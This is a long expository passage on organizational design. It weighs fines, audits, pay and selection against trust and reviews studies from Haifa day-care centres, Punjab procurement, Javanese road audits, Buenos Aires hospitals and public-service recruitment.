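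Gneezy and Rustichini themselves prefer to explain the result by what the fine taught parents about the owner, not by a change in anyone's conscience. The centres' contracts gave the closing time but did not say what would happen to parents who missed it, so an owner might eventually refuse to keep a child whose parents were often late. In their model, some owners would do this and others would never go beyond a fine, and parents cannot tell which kind they have. An owner who charges 10 shekels has probably revealed that she is one of the lenient ones. Parents then test how much lateness she will accept over several weeks, which fits the gradual rise in late pickups. Removing the fine gives them no reason to think she is stricter.

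*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the original study at ten centres and this time recorded each family's behaviour. Lateness rose again under a 10-shekel fine and rose further after the fine was removed. The increase was larger among families who had already been late more often. If the fine worked mainly by corrupting conscientious parents, one might expect the largest change among those who had usually been punctual. The result seems easier to explain if some parents had always found it hard to arrive on time and now knew what lateness would cost them.

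Which account is right matters a good deal for Frey's argument, though it hardly matters to the manager of a day-care centre, because a small fine made things worse under either one. If fines mislead people about the worst that can happen, an organization can solve the problem by stating a more serious penalty for repeated offences, but if fines destroy a sense of obligation, a more serious penalty might destroy more of it.

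### When a boss chooses to control

A laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), more closely resembles the relation between an employer and an employee. One player, the agent, started with 120 points, and the other, the principal, started with none. The agent could give up any number of points, and the principal received double that number. A selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal decided whether to leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

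| Minimum available to the principal | Average given when left free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

A minimum of 5 points forced selfish agents to give a little, but it annoyed so many of the others that the principal lost half of what she would otherwise have received. With a minimum of 20, she gained more from selfish agents than she lost from the rest. Most principals who could impose only 5 or 10 points chose not to, so they seem to have foreseen the reaction.

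Agents were more generous when the experimenters, rather than the principal, set the 10-point minimum. They apparently resented the principal's distrust more than the limit. Frey and colleagues similarly expect controls to do more damage when the person imposing them deals closely with the person they restrain. This weakens the case against constitutions for knaves. A rule that every purchase needs a second signature applies to everyone and usually predates the officer who has to follow it, so she has less reason to take it personally than she would an order from her boss to show him each invoice.

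Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner ran the 5-point and 10-point versions four more times, with 476 participants. They found that control usually reduced what people gave voluntarily, but mostly not by enough to make control unprofitable. They also repeated the original study's questionnaire, which asked people how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces, and got similar answers. People may expect to resent control more than they do when points worth real money are at stake. The hidden cost probably exists, but an employer should not assume it will exceed the benefit of control.

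### Penalties that are too weak

Bowles describes a pattern similar to the failures of small penalties in Haifa and small minimums in Zurich among villagers in rural Colombia who depended on forests for their living. In a game designed by Juan Camilo Cardenas and his colleagues, each villager privately chose how much to take from a shared forest. For eight rounds they took about midway between what was best for the group and what was best for themselves. Some groups were then allowed to talk before choosing, but not to make binding promises, and they took less. Others faced an official limit, occasional inspections and a fine too small to make obedience profitable. These villagers kept close to the limit for two rounds, then moved towards taking what was best for themselves. In the last three rounds they gave up only a fifth as much of their own income to protect the forest as the villagers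 who could talk.

Bowles concludes that the fine nearly extinguished the villagers' ethical motives. His measure needs careful interpretation because it is based on how far people departed from their own most profitable choice. The fine moved that choice closer to what was best for the group, so a selfish villager who faced the fine took less from the forest than one who did not.

*Machiavelli's Mistake*, a 2014 book draft by Bowles, describes a similar case at the Boston Fire Department. In December 2001 the department's commissioner noticed how many firefighters called in sick on Mondays and Fridays. He replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before, and the commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses. Over the next year the number of sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431.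 Firefighters may have felt insulted, or started to regard the 15 days as an allowance to use up. The lost bonuses gave them a separate grievance.

Bowles suspects that a heavier penalty would have stopped the false sick calls. He worries about the parts of the job that nobody can measure, such as how far a firefighter will go into a burning building. Penalties can bring people to work but cannot make them brave, so an employer who relies on penalties still needs goodwill.

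He also doubts that cleverer rewards could make goodwill unnecessary. A contract like Holmström's, which charges every partner the full amount of any shortfall, can get selfish people to work hard. But if bad luck cut the output of ten partners from $1 million to $800,000, each would lose her $100,000 share and owe the firm another $100,000. Few people could afford to sign such a contract, and the problem gets worse as the team grows.

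### What a few knaves can cost

Hume's defenders can accept nearly all of this evidence and still want strict rules, because a few dishonest people may do more harm than a general loss of goodwill. If two of 100 officers who award contracts would each steal $200,000 a year without a review, and a review would stop them both, it prevents $400,000 of theft. Leaving aside the reviewers' pay, the review does more harm than good only if resentment leads each of the 98 honest officers to do at least about $4,000 less useful work a year, which is a large drop. If the two thieves could steal only $500 worth of stationery each, a drop of about $10 per honest officer would be enough to make the review a mistake. Barings lacked a settlement manager, who might have offended many honest traders and still cost the bank less than Leeson did.

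Checks can also protect goodwill. In one experiment Bowles cites, students at Hokkaido University contributed more to a shared fund when they knew others would pay a penalty for giving too little, even though they faced no penalty themselves and their own contributions had become no more profitable. They seem to have been willing to give all along, provided others did not take advantage of them. A purchasing officer who sees a colleague accept holidays from a supplier year after year may likewise become discouraged because nobody checks.

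Bohnet and Frey, working with Steffen Huck, built a model in which the strength of the law affects which kinds of people prosper, and tested it in the laboratory. When the law reliably punishes broken contracts, even dishonest people keep them. When it seldom does, people deal only with partners they have reason to trust, so trustworthiness is rewarded and becomes more common. When enforcement is moderate, people are protected well enough to deal with almost anyone, but not well enough to make cheating unprofitable. Cheats then do better than honest people, and trustworthiness declines. An organization that adds a few weak checks to a department that has relied on trust may likewise end up with less trust than before and too little enforcement to replace it.

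### Pettit's order of remedies

The philosopher Philip Pettit proposes a way to guard against knaves without treating everyone as one. In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice*, first published in 1996, he contrasts designs centred on people who break the rules with designs centred on those who comply. He thinks most people do not usually calculate what they could gain by misbehaving. Heavy penalties may start them calculating, because people who hear of tough measures against slackers also learn that slacking is worth something.

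Pettit would begin by screening people or the choices open to them. The public body could appoint officers with a record of careful buying and give them a list of suppliers with no links to its staff. If that is not enough, he recommends penalties and rewards that support people who already behave well. These work largely through reputation, since most officers like their colleagues to know that they buy well. For example, the body could publish what each department pays for paper, which would please a good officer and embarrass a lazy one. The organization keeps severe penalties for the occasional knave and uses them only after milder ones have failed.

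Tena Sánchez, in *Estrategias de diseño institucional, cumplimiento y virtud cívica*, discusses Pettit together with Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who developed a similar approach for regulators. In their scheme, an inspector first tries to persuade a firm to comply, then warns it, then fines it, and closes it down only as a last resort. The firm has a reason to cooperate early because it knows the penalties will get harsher.

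The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine dealt with late parents in much this way. It already sent reminder letters to parents who arrived after half past six at its 32 after-school centres. In January 2013 it added fines, designed with the help of a working group that included parents. The town justified the fines by the trouble that lateness caused the staff and said little about money. The fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell from an average of 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

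Lateness fell by 40% in Asnières but rose in Haifa, and both explanations of the Haifa result can account for the difference. Consulting parents and talking about the staff may have preserved the parents' sense of obligation, while the threat of exclusion made it clear that they could face worse than a fine. But Deschamps and Pénin compare only one year with the next, and lateness was already rare in Asnières, at about 0.6% of pick-ups.

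Gradual penalties work best against small offences that people repeat. They give everyone only a light penalty for a first offence, which is tolerable if the offence takes up half an hour of a teacher's time but not if it loses a bank its capital. They also depend on detection, so an organization that follows Pettit must still check people it trusts.

### Choosing good people or punishing bad conduct

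The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) that in elections, screening, which Pettit prefers, conflicts with punishment. Voters can use an election to punish poor performance, as Hamilton expected, or to pick the candidate who seems most likely to govern well.

Suppose voters warn a mayor that they will dismiss her if she wastes more than $100,000, and she wastes $120,000. They had thought there was a 60% chance that she was able and public-spirited, and the waste lowers their estimate to 58%. They put her challenger's chance at 50%. Dismissing her wouldn't recover the money, so they do better to keep her. If she foresees this, she has little reason to fear the warning. The threat is believable only if the candidates seem equally good, or if the offence would lower voters' opinion of the mayor so much that they would no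 longer want her anyway. Employers face the same difficulty when they threaten to dismiss their best engineer for missing deadlines.

Fearon thinks many voters see elections mainly as a way to choose good people. For instance, voters often support term limits, which make little sense if the hope of re-election keeps politicians honest, but more sense if voters distrust anyone too eager to stay in office.

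Jane Mansbridge, also a political scientist, made a broader case for careful selection in *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation* (2009). Voters don't need to monitor a representative closely if she already shares their aims, and she can respond sensibly to events that nobody foresaw at the election. Mansbridge expects selection to be the better method when enough candidates share the principal's aims and the principal can recognize them.

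The cost of each approach depends on the post. In this example, one recruit in five is misaligned and would cost the organization $20,000 a year. Long interviews and a trial period cost $5,000 and reduce the risk to one in ten. A check that prevents the misconduct entirely costs $3,000 a year. The table shows the average total cost of each approach, including any remaining harm.

| Post | No precautions | Careful selection | Check |
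|---|---|---|---|
| Held for ten years | $40,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| Held for two years | $8,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| Held for ten years, with possible harm of $100,000 a year | $200,000 | $105,000 | $30,000 |
| Held for ten years, where only a second expert can do the checking, at $15,000 a year | $40,000 | $25,000 | $150,000 |

Selection happens once and its benefit lasts as long as the person stays, so it suits long careers and expert work that outsiders can't easily judge. It is a poor defence where one bad appointment could do enormous damage. Most sizeable organizations have posts of every type in the table, so they need more than one safeguard. For example, a research institute that rightly trusts its chemists should still require two signatures on its cheques.

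### Pay, careers and the people who apply

An organization of 30,000 cannot keep out every untrustworthy recruit, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but it may be able to change the proportion who apply, because what it offers affects who applies. Safelite's piece rates attracted faster installers, and public employers might fear that better pay will attract people who care only about money.

Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested how pay affects who applies when a Mexican government programme recruited 350 development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. They report in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013) that they randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos. The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on an intelligence test, had earned more in their previous jobs and showed no less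 motivation for public service. It also made successful candidates about 15 percentage points more likely to accept the post, and it helped most in the municipalities where people least wanted to work.

Job applicants have a reason to give public-spirited answers, but this was true at both wages, so it should not distort the comparison much. A more important limit is that the experiment covered recruitment and did not measure how well the agents later worked.

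An experiment in Zambia did follow recruits into their jobs. In 2010 the government created a new post for health workers in rural communities. Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee describe the recruitment in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020). Posters invited people to advance their careers in 24 districts, chosen at random from 48, and to serve their community in the other 24. All recruits had the same training, pay and prospects once hired, so later differences between the two groups should reflect who had applied.

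The career posters attracted some applicants who cared less about others, but these were mostly weaker candidates, and the selection panels turned them down. The people hired through the career posters were more able than those hired through the service posters and about as public-spirited, so ambition and public spirit were evidently compatible in this group. They visited 29% more households, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by about a quarter relative to the areas with the service posters. These results were partly due to the panels, because an employer that hired applicants at random would have taken on the selfish ones too.

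In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Erika Deserranno reported a less encouraging result from Uganda, where a charity was recruiting village health promoters. She varied how much the job advertisements said a promoter could earn. Advertising higher earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged the most public-spirited people, who took it as a sign that the job did less for the community. Those people also stayed longer and performed better when hired.

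The post in Uganda was new, and applicants had little to judge it by except the earnings. They used the pay to infer what the job was like, much as the parents in Haifa may have used the fine to infer what the owner was like. Higher pay is probably safer when everyone already knows the job is useful, or when the employer can tell public-spirited applicants from the others.

### Do dishonest people seek public jobs?

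Honesty is harder to test than ability, because dishonest applicants will say they are honest. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang, 2017) measured cheating with a dice game. More than 600 university students in Bangalore, India, each rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, and higher numbers earned them more money. Nobody could prove that a student had lied about any one roll. But 42 honest rolls add up to 147 on average, and fewer than one honest person in 500 would reach 180, so the totals showed that a great many students had cheated.

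The students who reported above-average totals were about 6% more likely to want a government job. Government nurses who seemed to cheat more in the game were also more likely to be absent from work without a good reason. Hanna and Wang found that hiring the most able applicants would not change the average level of dishonesty. The difficult entrance examinations that many large bureaucracies use to choose staff would therefore not keep cheats out.

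Sebastian Barfort, Nikolaj Harmon, Frederik Hjorth and Asmus Leth Olsen ran a similar game with students in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019) reports the opposite pattern, with students who wanted public jobs cheating less than those heading for private firms. The dishonest students cared more about money, and private firms paid better. Barfort and his colleagues infer that raising public pay in Denmark would attract more dishonest candidates.

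Both results can occur in a simple example. Suppose a private job pays $50,000 and a government job pays $40,000. A public-spirited person values the chance to serve at $15,000 a year, and a dishonest person places no value on it but will take any bribes. Without bribes, the government job is worth $55,000 to the public-spirited person and $40,000 to the dishonest one, so only the public-spirited person applies. If an official can collect $20,000 a year in bribes, the job is worth $60,000 to the dishonest person, who now applies. Public-spirited people may also find service less satisfying among dishonest colleagues. If that lowers the value of service to $5,000, the government job is worth only $45,000 to them and they take the private job.

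Barfort and his colleagues predict that raising government pay to $52,000 in the country without bribes would attract dishonest applicants who had stayed away. In the country with bribes, the same raise would make the job worth $57,000 to public-spirited people and bring them back, but it would not drive out anyone else. Paying inspectors well, as Becker and Stigler advise, may therefore improve the pool of applicants in one place and worsen it in another.

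Jordan Gans-Morse's *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption Is Widespread* (2022) used such games with students at two universities in Russia. Even though corruption is widespread there, students who wanted public careers were on the whole less willing to cheat or bribe than those who wanted private ones. This difference was not clear for students aiming for the federal civil service. Public jobs vary in how much they offer a person looking for bribes, and a job granting permits offers far more than a teaching job. The study also relied on students' stated plans, and some of them will end up in other careers.

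If the opportunity to take bribes attracts dishonest applicants, checks also affect who applies. Counting the boxes of paper stops the current officer from billing for deliveries that never arrived, and it makes her job less attractive to anyone who would want to do the same. The organization doesn't have to identify dishonest applicants, because they look for work elsewhere.

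## What field studies show when checks and rewards are changed

The government of Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people, let researchers loosen the checks on some of its purchasing officers and offer bonuses to others. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) reports that officers given more freedom paid lower prices, while bonuses had little clear effect. However, audits reduced theft in a larger experiment in Indonesia, and the Punjab results themselves suggest that the value of a check depends heavily on who does the checking.

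### Purchasing officers in Punjab

Each government office in Punjab has one officer who buys its paper, pens, soap and light bulbs. She collects quotes, chooses a supplier and takes delivery, but she cannot pay until the district branch of the Accountant General, a federal agency, has approved her paperwork. The auditors can keep asking for more documents while the supplier waits. Many more officers said that incomplete paperwork would severely damage their careers than said that overpaying would.

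Officers paid very different prices for equivalent goods. One paid 0.70 rupees a sheet for printer paper worth 1.25, and another paid 1.80 for paper of the same value. According to VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the research, officers paid between 3.5 and 115 rupees for pens worth 25.

In June 2014 the researchers randomly assigned 688 offices in 26 of the province's 36 districts to four groups, and 587 offices took part. A control group of 136 offices kept the old rules. The other three groups, of about 150 offices each, received more autonomy, bonuses or both. All the offices recorded their purchases of 25 standard goods on a website, and the researchers made random visits to check the entries. After two years they had data on more than 21,000 purchases, detailed enough to compare prices for nearly identical items.

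Officers in the autonomy group received 100,000 rupees in cash (about $1,000, or roughly a tenth of an average officer's budget), which they could spend without asking the auditors first. For their other purchases, the finance department issued a checklist of the documents that auditors could lawfully demand. Auditors still had to approve ordinary purchases before payment, and they could examine the cash purchases after the end of the financial year. The researchers also tried to have budgets released earlier but could not.

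A committee led by a senior private-sector accountant and the head of the province's procurement regulator decided the bonuses. It started from the researchers' ranking of officers by the prices they paid, but was free to change the order. The top 7.5% of officers received two months' salary, the next 22.5% one month's, the next 45% half a month's, and the bottom quarter nothing. Across all officers, the bonus averaged 0.6 of a month's salary, or 5% of annual pay.

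### The effect on prices

In the second year, when both changes were in force, officers with only autonomy paid 8% to 9% less than the control group for comparable goods. Officers with only bonuses paid 2% to 3% less, a difference that chance could easily explain. Officers with both paid 7% to 9% less. The lower prices do not seem to reflect worse goods, because none of the groups clearly changed what they bought.

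The experiment gives fairly good evidence that autonomy worked, but weaker evidence that it worked better than bonuses. If the two had the same effect, a gap this wide would appear in about 8% to 15% of such experiments.

Autonomy cost the government almost nothing and saved enough to fund five schools or 75 hospital beds for a year. Bonuses may also have saved more than they cost, since a small cut in price adds up over many purchases. VoxDev puts the saving at $1.45 for every dollar of bonus, but that estimate is so uncertain that the government may have lost money.

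Officers did not think a lack of rewards was the main problem. Bandiera and colleagues asked those in the control group to divide 100 points among possible reasons for poor value. Officers gave only 4.5 points to having nothing to gain from better prices. They gave about 25 to the late release of budgets, about 13 to a shortage of petty cash, and about 13 to auditors whose requirements were unclear or who expected inside connections or "speed money". Officers had an obvious reason to blame others, but the experiment supports at least part of their complaint.

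### Competing bribe-takers

To explain the results, Bandiera and colleagues use a model in which officers and auditors can each be good, meaning aligned with the public, or bad, meaning corrupt or just lazy. Both faults raise prices, since a supplier who expects to pay a bribe or wait months for payment will charge more.

Organizations usually have auditors to make bad purchasing officers behave better, and good auditors do this, but a bad auditor makes even a good officer's purchases more expensive. If both are bad, prices may be higher than if the officer worked alone, because each adds a bribe or a delay.

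*Corruption* (1993), by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, describes this last effect. Suppose 100 suppliers want to sell to a public body, and each extra dollar of bribes drives one of them away. A single corrupt official who controlled every approval would demand $50, keep 50 suppliers and collect $2,500. If two officials each control a necessary approval and set their bribes separately, each will demand about $33. The total bribe rises to about $67, only 33 suppliers remain, and the officials together collect about $2,200. They collect less because each ignores the bribes the other loses when his own demand drives suppliers away.

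Shleifer and Vishny point out that having more officials can also reduce bribery if any one of them can grant the approval. An American who is asked for a bribe at one passport office can go to another. The risk of more bribery comes from giving several people a veto over the same transaction, which is how many organizations design their checks.

Truck drivers in the Indonesian province of Aceh faced this problem at checkpoints. Surveyors for *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009) rode along on 304 trips in Aceh and a neighbouring province and saw drivers make more than 6,000 illegal payments. When the army and police withdrew from some checkpoints, officials at the remaining ones charged more per stop, as the theory predicts.

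An example shows when auditors are worth having. Suppose no one will sell a box of paper for less than 100, and the officer and auditor affect the price as follows.

| | No auditor | Good auditor | Bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 116 |
| Bad officer | 120 | 112 | 124 |

Half the officers are bad. Autonomy removes the auditor, so the average price is 110 whatever the auditors are like. Bonuses leave the auditor in place but, in the model, make every officer behave like a good one. The average prices are then:

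| Share of auditors who are bad | Old rules | Autonomy | Bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 107.4 | 110 | 101.6 |
| 50% | 113 | 110 | 108 |
| 90% | 118.6 | 110 | 114.4 |

When most auditors are good, autonomy raises prices because it frees bad officers from a useful restraint. When most auditors are bad, autonomy lowers prices by more than bonuses do. It breaks even when two in seven auditors, or about 29%, are bad. Auditors therefore have to be considerably better than the officers they check before auditing saves money. When half the officers and half the auditors are bad, removing the auditors saves 3.

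Bonuses reduce the price in every row, but they save 5.8 when 10% of auditors are bad and only 4.2 when 90% are. If bad auditors could take everything a good officer saved, so that a good officer under a bad auditor also ended up paying 124, bonuses would save only 0.6 with 90% bad auditors.

The model's assumptions about bonuses are generous. A prize of half a month's salary might persuade a lazy officer to phone another supplier, but it is unlikely to reform one who takes large bribes. The model also implies that combining bonuses with autonomy should lower prices at least as much as either does alone, and in the example the combination lowers the price to 100. But in Punjab, officers with both did no better than those with autonomy alone. The estimates may be too imprecise to detect an extra benefit, or the bonuses may have improved officers less than the model assumes.

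### Slow and prompt auditors

Bandiera and colleagues could not directly observe which auditors were bad, so they used delay as a sign of a bad auditor. Punjab's financial year ends in June, when unspent budgets lapse, and an auditor who holds up bills until then puts officers under great pressure. The researchers calculated the share of purchases that each district's auditors approved in June of the first year.

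Where auditors left less than 22% of approvals until June, autonomy made no difference to prices. Under slower auditors, autonomy reduced prices by around 15%. Bonuses instead reduced prices by about 6% under prompt auditors, and this effect had disappeared once auditors left 48% of approvals until June. A simpler calculation in the same paper puts the effect of bonuses under prompt auditors at about 11%, so its size is uncertain.

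The researchers had not planned this comparison. They thought of it while discussing the experiment with officers, and unplanned comparisons are more likely to turn up patterns that arose by chance. They also did not assign auditors to districts at random, so districts with slow auditors might differ in other ways that matter. The slow districts were not noticeably poorer or larger, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The comparison also rests on only 26 audit offices, one per district.

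Other evidence from the experiment fits the explanation. Autonomy made very long delays rarer only where the auditors were slow. Officers with autonomy spent 16% more time on purchasing, though less of it negotiating with auditors, and officers with bonuses spent 14% more. The extra time and the lower prices occurred under the same kinds of auditors. However, officers reported their own hours and may have exaggerated them.

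Faster payment alone probably cannot explain the savings. The cash covered about a tenth of the budget, so to lower the whole bill by 8.5%, suppliers would have had to charge 85% more when they waited six months for payment than when they were paid in cash, equivalent to an interest rate of 242% a year. The calculation leaves out any time that the checklist saved on ordinary purchases, but the implied rate is high enough to suggest that officers also looked harder for good prices.

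A reform in Chile supports the narrower point that late payment is expensive. From 2014, suppliers with standing contracts to serve public hospitals could stop deliveries to a hospital until it paid its overdue bills. *Prompt payment enforcement on FA* (2026) compares hospitals that had paid many bills late with those that had paid few. The late payers reduced their delays more. This lowered suppliers' cost of waiting, which led to lower prices, and there was no sign of worse care. The reform was not randomized. Chile reduced delays by giving a new check to suppliers, who had a strong motive to use it, whereas Punjab reduced them by taking some power from the auditors.

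The Punjab researchers tried to identify bad officers with a dice game like the one that detected cheating among students in Bangalore, but officers' scores did not predict the prices they paid. This result offers little support for replacing auditors with honesty tests for recruits.

### Audits of village roads

Auditors did more good in Indonesia, where they came from outside and could not hold up payments. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly selected some subdistricts and arranged for their villages to be told, before construction began, that they were certain to be audited.

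To find out how much money went missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. The research team also asked workers about their wages and suppliers about their prices, then compared the road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand blows away even when nobody steals any, so the team built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

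In villages that faced only the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main road materials and labour was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, though his estimates range from about five to nine depending on the method and on which parts of the project he included.

Villages that were certain to be audited still left almost a fifth of the money unaccounted for. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were usually missing receipts or improperly run tenders, which did not prove that anyone had stolen. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so they mainly had to fear the public meeting at which the auditors read out their findings. In an earlier version of the paper, Olken estimated that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% in villages whose head faced re-election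 within two years. Hamilton would have expected this, since those heads could lose their jobs and voters were about to learn how they had behaved.

Audits also appear to have shifted some self-serving behaviour into hiring, which the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project's head became about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Favouritism is a more likely explanation than officials trusting these relatives to work well, because villagers with many other social ties did not benefit in the same way.

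The audits were still worth their cost. Each one cost about $335, plus $31 of villagers' time, and reduced theft by about $468. Olken puts the net benefit at about $245 per village, after counting the longer life of better roads and the cost of raising taxes to pay the auditors.

He also tested whether villagers could do the checking. In some villages his team handed out several hundred invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in others it attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations. Attendance rose by about 40% in villages that received only invitations, but neither measure clearly reduced missing spending overall.

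Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but the theft of materials continued. A worker who spoke up could recover her own pay, whereas someone who complained about $500 worth of missing gravel in a village of 2,500 adults would recover only 20 cents' worth of road and might make an enemy. A small equal share in a large firm is a weak incentive for the same reason.

The comment forms reduced missing spending by about five to nine percentage points when schools distributed them, but not when neighbourhood heads did. The heads seem to have given the forms to people who would write favourable comments. Officials can thus weaken a check by choosing who carries it out, as a chief executive can by nominating lenient directors.

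Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that encouraging villagers to take part reduced missing spending in villages with no audit, but had no effect where an audit was coming. They argue that villagers leave the checking to official auditors when they expect an audit. If so, a second check can add little to the first, even when nobody takes a bribe. They looked for this pattern years after the original study, so it needs testing elsewhere.

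Auditors who inspect finished work cannot demand money for releasing a payment, which may explain why audits helped in Java and caused trouble in Punjab. Bandiera and colleagues recommend auditing finished work and suggest promising auditors a share of the total savings. The auditors could still take bribes to stay silent, as in Tirole's model of collusion, but they could no longer make an honest officer wait until June.

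### Pay and audits in Buenos Aires hospitals

In September 1996 the city of Buenos Aires began requiring its 33 public hospitals to report what they paid for supplies. From October it sent them lists of which hospitals had paid the most and the least for each item.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, found that hospitals paid 15% less for basic standard goods during the first nine months of the crackdown. Prices then rose, but stayed 10% below their original level. Schargrodsky, Mera and Weinschelbaum (2000), who studied the same policy earlier in *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina*, noted that prices began to fall before the first lists went out. Purchasing managers therefore cannot have been responding only to news about cheaper suppliers, and must have become more honest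 or worked harder once they knew they were being monitored.

U4's *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption*, a brief from an anti-corruption research centre, suggests that prices later rose because purchasing managers got used to reporting them and noticed that nothing happened to those who overpaid. A second U4 brief, *Pay for honesty* (2008), reports that the city never dismissed, disciplined or even investigated a purchasing manager while it was collecting the data.

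The managers earned an average of $1,295 a month, about $375 more than they could have expected elsewhere. The 2000 study found no sign that better-paid managers bought more cheaply. Di Tella and Schargrodsky looked at each phase of the crackdown separately and found that pay made no difference to prices at first, when managers expected the strictest auditing. In the last phase, when auditing was moderate, a manager who earned 10% more paid at least 2% less for supplies.

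Becker and Stigler's condition for honesty implies this pattern, because pay should matter most when detection is possible but not almost certain. The city dismissed nobody, which makes the result somewhat puzzling, but managers in the last phase may have feared penalties that never came.

The city introduced the policy in all its hospitals at once, so something else could have lowered prices at the same time. But prices fell so quickly that the policy is the most likely cause. The evidence on pay is weaker, because hospitals with better-paid managers may have differed in other ways.

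Higher pay can also accompany more corruption. U4 reports that Venezuelan hospitals with better-paid purchasing managers spent more on the same supplies. Hospital staff thought corrupt purchasing had only a 31% chance of being detected, and many hospitals had never punished anyone for misconduct. Researchers suspected some directors and managers were colluding and sharing both the high salaries and the bribes. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, which compares countries over time, finds that raising public pay may reduce corruption where officials earn similar amounts but increase it where their pay is very unequal.

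### Bonuses for tax collectors

Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016), in *Tax Farming Redux*, tested much stronger rewards for property tax collectors in Punjab's towns and cities. They randomly chose some collection areas for bonuses that rose with revenue. Some schemes also rewarded accurate assessments and taxpayer satisfaction. After two years, the areas with bonuses collected about 10% more than the others. The scheme that rewarded only revenue raised it by about 14%, and taxpayers under that scheme were almost as satisfied as those under the other schemes.

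The extra money came from a small number of properties that collectors began to tax at their true value. Most owners paid no more tax than before, but they reported paying higher bribes.

Suppose a landlord owes 10,000 rupees, and the collector offers to record 4,000. The false record saves the landlord 6,000 rupees, and if the two split this evenly, the bribe is 3,000. Now suppose the government offers the collector 30% of any extra revenue. He could earn 1,800 rupees by recording the true amount, so he will not accept a smaller bribe. If they split the remaining 4,200 evenly, the bribe rises to 3,900, and the government gains revenue only if the two fail to agree.

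Bonuses clearly affected behaviour here, and they raised the measured result more reliably than the bonuses for purchasing officers. They were much larger relative to pay, and a tax collector can raise an assessment without an auditor's approval. But the collector's power over taxpayers also let him use the bonus to bargain for larger bribes. The scheme would have looked like a complete success if judged only by revenue. To stop the larger bribes, the government would have needed someone who did not share in the proceeds to check assessments.

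### Autonomy in ministries and laws across countries

In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) combined engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, such as wells and clinics, with a survey of how the responsible civil service organizations managed their staff. Organizations that gave staff one standard deviation more autonomy than average completed about 18% more of their projects, while those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring completed about 14% fewer.

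These comparisons are between existing organizations and were not experiments, so failing projects may have led managers to monitor more closely, and competent staff may have won more freedom. Rasul and Rogger also measured incentives and monitoring together, so their result cannot show whether rewards or checks caused the harm. They suggest that managers rewarded the wrong tasks and relied on subjective judgements, which fits the multitask problem. Their findings make it less likely that the autonomy result in Punjab is peculiar to that place, but they add little about how autonomy compares with bonuses.

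*Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (Bosio, Djankov and colleagues, 2022) compared purchasing laws in 187 countries. Overall, strict laws were not associated with better results. Stricter limits on officials' discretion were associated with better purchasing in countries whose public sector had little capacity, but not in more capable ones. In the paper's model, such limits may do harm in more capable countries because they prevent good officials from using their judgement.

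This seems to conflict with the Punjab experiment, since Pakistan is not a rich country. Part of the explanation is that the model's prediction for Punjab depends on how auditors compare with officers, not on how honest officials are overall. Bandiera and colleagues note that the two groups usually share a culture and face similar temptations. A country with many corrupt purchasing officers is likely to have many corrupt auditors too, so adding a second veto there may make things worse.

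The conflict also shrinks given what autonomy meant in Punjab. The checklist was itself a strict rule that limited auditors' discretion. Officers did better partly because they knew exactly which documents they needed. A law that told both officers and auditors what to do could help for the same reason, even in a country where neither group is very trustworthy.

The cross-country comparison is weak evidence about causes, since countries with strict laws differ from others in many other ways. The experiments in Punjab and Java give much stronger evidence about the effects of their changes, but each covers only one setting. Neither kind of study shows that a rule that worked in one country will work in another.

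### Small purchases and large frauds

An officer in Punjab could take at most $1,000 from the cash she was free to spend, and she would risk her career by taking it. An official who awards a $50 million hospital contract might receive a 5% kickback, or $2.5 million, which is more than she could earn in a lifetime of honest work. The experiment therefore supports fewer advance checks on purchases of paper and soap, but it provides little evidence on whether anyone should award a hospital contract alone.

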